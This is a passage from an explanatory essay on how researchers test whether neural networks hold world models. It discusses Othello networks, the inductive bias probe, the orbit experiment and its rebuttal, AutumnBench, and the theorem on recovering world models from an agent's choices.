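Vafa and colleagues also tested the two original Othello networks. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with other legal ones, 97% of the random-game network's games remained legal, compared with 5% of the championship network's.

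Probes had already suggested that the championship network represented the board less accurately, but the gap in behaviour is far larger. The threshold may again explain part of this gap, since expert players avoid many legal moves. The illegal moves after detours are real errors, however, and they show that two networks of the same design can differ greatly in how well they follow the rules outside familiar play.

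The tests also work through prompts alone. Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models clues about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues settled the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it judged further clues consistently only 21% of the time. Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters scored highest on this measure, at 53%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

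These measures require the researcher to know the automaton. That is easy for Othello but impossible for a real kitchen, where nobody can list the states or say exactly which sequences of events are valid.

### How a model learns a new task

A second kind of test gives a trained model something new to learn. Many rules fit any small set of examples, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some of these rules rather than others. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue that a network with a world model should tend to learn rules that depend on the state of the world.

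Their "inductive bias probe" is not a probe in the usual sense, because it reads no activations. For Othello, the researchers assign each board a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune the network on a small set of labelled games, look at its predictions for other games, and repeat the process with new labels. Let m(x) be the prediction for game x after fine-tuning, and φ(x) the board that the game leads to. The two scores are

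R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)),

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)).

R-IB is high if games that reach the same board get the same prediction, and D-IB is high if games that reach different boards often get different predictions. Both scores depend only on the predictions and on whether two boards are the same, so it makes no difference whether the researcher labels the discs black and white or mine and yours. That choice of labels reversed the conclusion drawn from linear probes.

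Vafa and colleagues compared five network designs on Othello and on a simpler world in which an agent moves along a line of five positions. The RNN and LSTM are older recurrent networks, and Mamba and Mamba-2 are state-space models. In each pair of scores in the table, the first is for a network that starts from random weights and the second is for one already trained to predict the next token. Scores range from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one.

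| Design | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

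On the line, the trained transformer had the lowest scores of the five on both measures. On Othello it had the highest R-IB, so these results don't support a general ranking of architectures. Training on Othello also lowered D-IB for every architecture, which means the networks learned to treat some different boards alike.

The boards the networks merged tended to have the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to write out the whole board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. This fits the idea of state abstraction, in which a network keeps what its task needs. It is also compatible with the linear probes that read nearly every square of Othello-GPT, because a network can hold the full board and still rely on legal moves when it learns something new from a few examples.

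### Orbits without Newton

In the best-known experiment of the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star and r is the distance between them.

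The predicted forces were poor. The researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law the predictions followed. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model given the true masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned separate rules of thumb for predicting orbits, without learning the physics that produces them.

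Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) object in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning changes the network under study. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared the fine-tuned network with a linear probe on the original, frozen one. On 50 test sets with physical conditions outside the training range, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network's. A linear probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, so the force was easier to read from the network than from its input.

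Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most. Individual neurons there became less correlated with speed and distance, but their correlation with mass did not fall. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, whereas the original training data covered a wide range. The researchers think such narrow data led the network to discard variables it had previously tracked.

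Fine-tuning can also exaggerate what a network had already learned. In a simulation of exploding stars, none of the networks had learned to predict the next state well, and linear probes for total internal energy had correlations of about 0.2 at best. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71. The network had apparently learned to predict the energy by training on the labels, as a powerful probe can.

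The objection is strong against the claim that the orbit network contained no trace of Newtonian force. But the probe's 0.91 is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose which layer to read by its performance on the same 50 test sets. The formula they recovered from the probe contained a 1/r² term plus a leftover term in distance and star mass, so it was only partly Newton's law.

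Vafa and colleagues' result still holds for the fine-tuned model. It matters to anyone who adapts a network to a new physics problem with similar data, because the network may stop using the physics. Their study measures what a network relies on when it is trained further, while the probe measures what can be read from the network when it is frozen. The probe also needs the network's weights, so it can't replace a behavioural test on a closed model.

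### Exploring first, then answering

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe WorldTest in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. This two-phase test avoids changing the weights by giving an agent an unfamiliar world to explore. In the first phase, the agent acts freely, with no reward or goal, and can restart the world at any time. In the second, it gets a specific task in a changed version of that world. The agent knows beforehand what type of task to expect, but not the details.

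AutumnBench puts this into practice with 43 small grid worlds and 129 tasks. In one world, the agent moves a sensor around while a blue bar gives a noisy reading of the distance to the nearest treasure, and clicking on a hidden treasure reveals it. Each world has three tasks:

- In masked-frame prediction, the agent watches a partly hidden sequence and chooses the missing part of the last frame from six options.
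- In change detection, one of the world's rules changes during play, and the agent has to say when. Late answers get partial credit and early ones usually get none.
- In planning, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, and can no longer restart.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, all released between March and July 2025. People did better than the models in every environment and on every type of task. Claude never restarted 31 of the 43 environments, while people restarted every one at least once and then tended to repeat similar sequences of actions, as someone testing a hypothesis would. In their written reasoning, the models often kept to a rule they had inferred earlier even after noticing evidence against it.

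The size of the human lead is hard to judge. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the human score is the 80th percentile of their results, so on a task scored 0 or 1, people get full marks even if only about a quarter of them succeed. Warrier and colleagues chose the 80th percentile because many online participants make little effort, but each model had just one attempt per problem. People also saw a moving picture, whereas the models read the grid as lists of colour names. The models' scores varied with the wording of the prompt, though the gap stayed large for every wording tried.

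Newer systems have done much better on similar material. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho that scored 100% in July 2026, at a cost of $2,986, on the public demonstration games of ARC-AGI-3, another benchmark of interactive games. This was a community entry on public games, with no matched group of people, so it doesn't show how AI systems would now compare with people on AutumnBench. But the human lead over models from mid-2025 is no longer reliable evidence of what AI systems can do.

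Tycho can have a world model written as a program, test it against evidence and use it to plan. This directly addresses the weaknesses Warrier and colleagues found in exploration and in changing beliefs. It also makes a high score harder to interpret, because a behavioural test evaluates the whole system, and the world model may be in a file that anyone can open, with no comparable representation inside the network that wrote it.

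A low score is also ambiguous, because an agent may fail by exploring badly, forgetting what it saw, or planning poorly with an accurate model. Linear probes can sometimes distinguish these cases, as they did for the agents that balanced a pole on a cart.

### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently capable agent's choices reveal how its environment works. The paper defines a world model as the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, which is more than most probing studies test for.

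In this method, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.3. The researcher gives the agent a goal it can achieve in either of two ways. It can turn left and then see the door open at most k times in ten presses, or turn right and then see it open more than k times. The agent's turn shows which outcome it treats as more likely.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Best first move |
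|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | right |
| 2 | 0.38 | right |
| 3 | 0.65 | left |
| 4 | 0.85 | left |

The best agent switches from right to left at k = 3, so the researcher estimates the probability as 3/10. An imperfect agent might switch a little early or late, but longer series of presses narrow the estimate.

For the theorem, the environment must have a finite number of states, fixed probabilities and at least two actions. The agent must see the state fully and be able to get from any state to any other. A single game of Othello fails this last condition, because an occupied square never becomes empty again. The agent must also choose its actions deterministically and accept any goal made of up to n steps. Its chance of success on each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error of the recovered model is then at most

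√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.3, n = 101 and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the bound is 0.065. If the agent succeeds half as often as the best one could, the bound rises to 0.092. But for a rare event with P = 0.001, the bound for the perfect agent is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so even a very capable agent may know almost nothing about unlikely outcomes. Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action need no world model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover one from their choices.

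The method was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee that the recovered probabilities would be accurate. They were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The procedure is the same for every architecture and needs no weights or labels, which Richens and colleagues note as an advantage over probes. But even their small environment has 2,000 possible transitions, each of which takes a series of questions to estimate, and Othello has far more. The method can also miss knowledge that a probe would find, because an agent may represent its world accurately and still plan badly.

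Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the full state, provided δ is below one half. If every state looks the same to the agent, only its first move requires knowledge, because it has to pick the likelier bet. After that, it can satisfy the goals in the proof as well as possible by acting at random, since it has unlimited time and will eventually try the relevant action often enough. It may never know that it has succeeded. Cifuentes suggests stating goals in terms of what the agent can observe. An agent could then be optimal without knowing the underlying world, and how much anyone could recover from its choices is an open question.

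### The lookup table

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg reject behaviour as the basis for defining a world model. A program could predict every board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a table. It would never make a mistake, but they think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game.

The table would need about 550,000 rows, one for each possible sequence of moves, and would fit on an ordinary computer. It would get perfect scores for compression and distinction, because both depend only on outputs. In principle, a table of good actions for every history and goal would also satisfy the theorem of Richens and colleagues, and a researcher could extract the transition probabilities from it. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices contain this information, but explicitly do not claim that the agent uses it to plan. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg ask a separate question,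 whether the state has a simple form inside the network.

A behavioural test can still rule out a lookup table when the table would be too large to store. If Othello players had only three choices per move on average, over 60 moves, there would be about 4 × 10²⁸ possible games, far too many for Othello-GPT to store one by one.

The compression test is particularly good at detecting a partial table. If a network had memorised a separate answer for each history, nothing would make it treat two unfamiliar routes to the same intersection alike. A table with one row for each intersection, listing the streets that leave it, would pass the test. But that table is a street map, and few people would deny that a network using it had a model of the city. The objection therefore applies only to tables that list histories.

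Even a large test can be passed from memory if its questions were in the training data, which outsiders usually can't check for a closed model. The test then has to use something new, such as a randomly generated world or a game whose rules the evaluator has just changed. AutumnBench keeps some of its problems private for this reason. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg themselves say the crucial question is often whether good performance will carry over to new conditions, which a behavioural test can examine directly.

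Ruling out a lookup table still leaves several possibilities open. The Othello network could pass a behavioural test by keeping an up-to-date board in its residual stream, by recomputing the board from the list of moves each time, or by combining many local rules that rarely conflict. If all three gave the same moves on every game, no such test could tell them apart, and a researcher would have to look inside the network.
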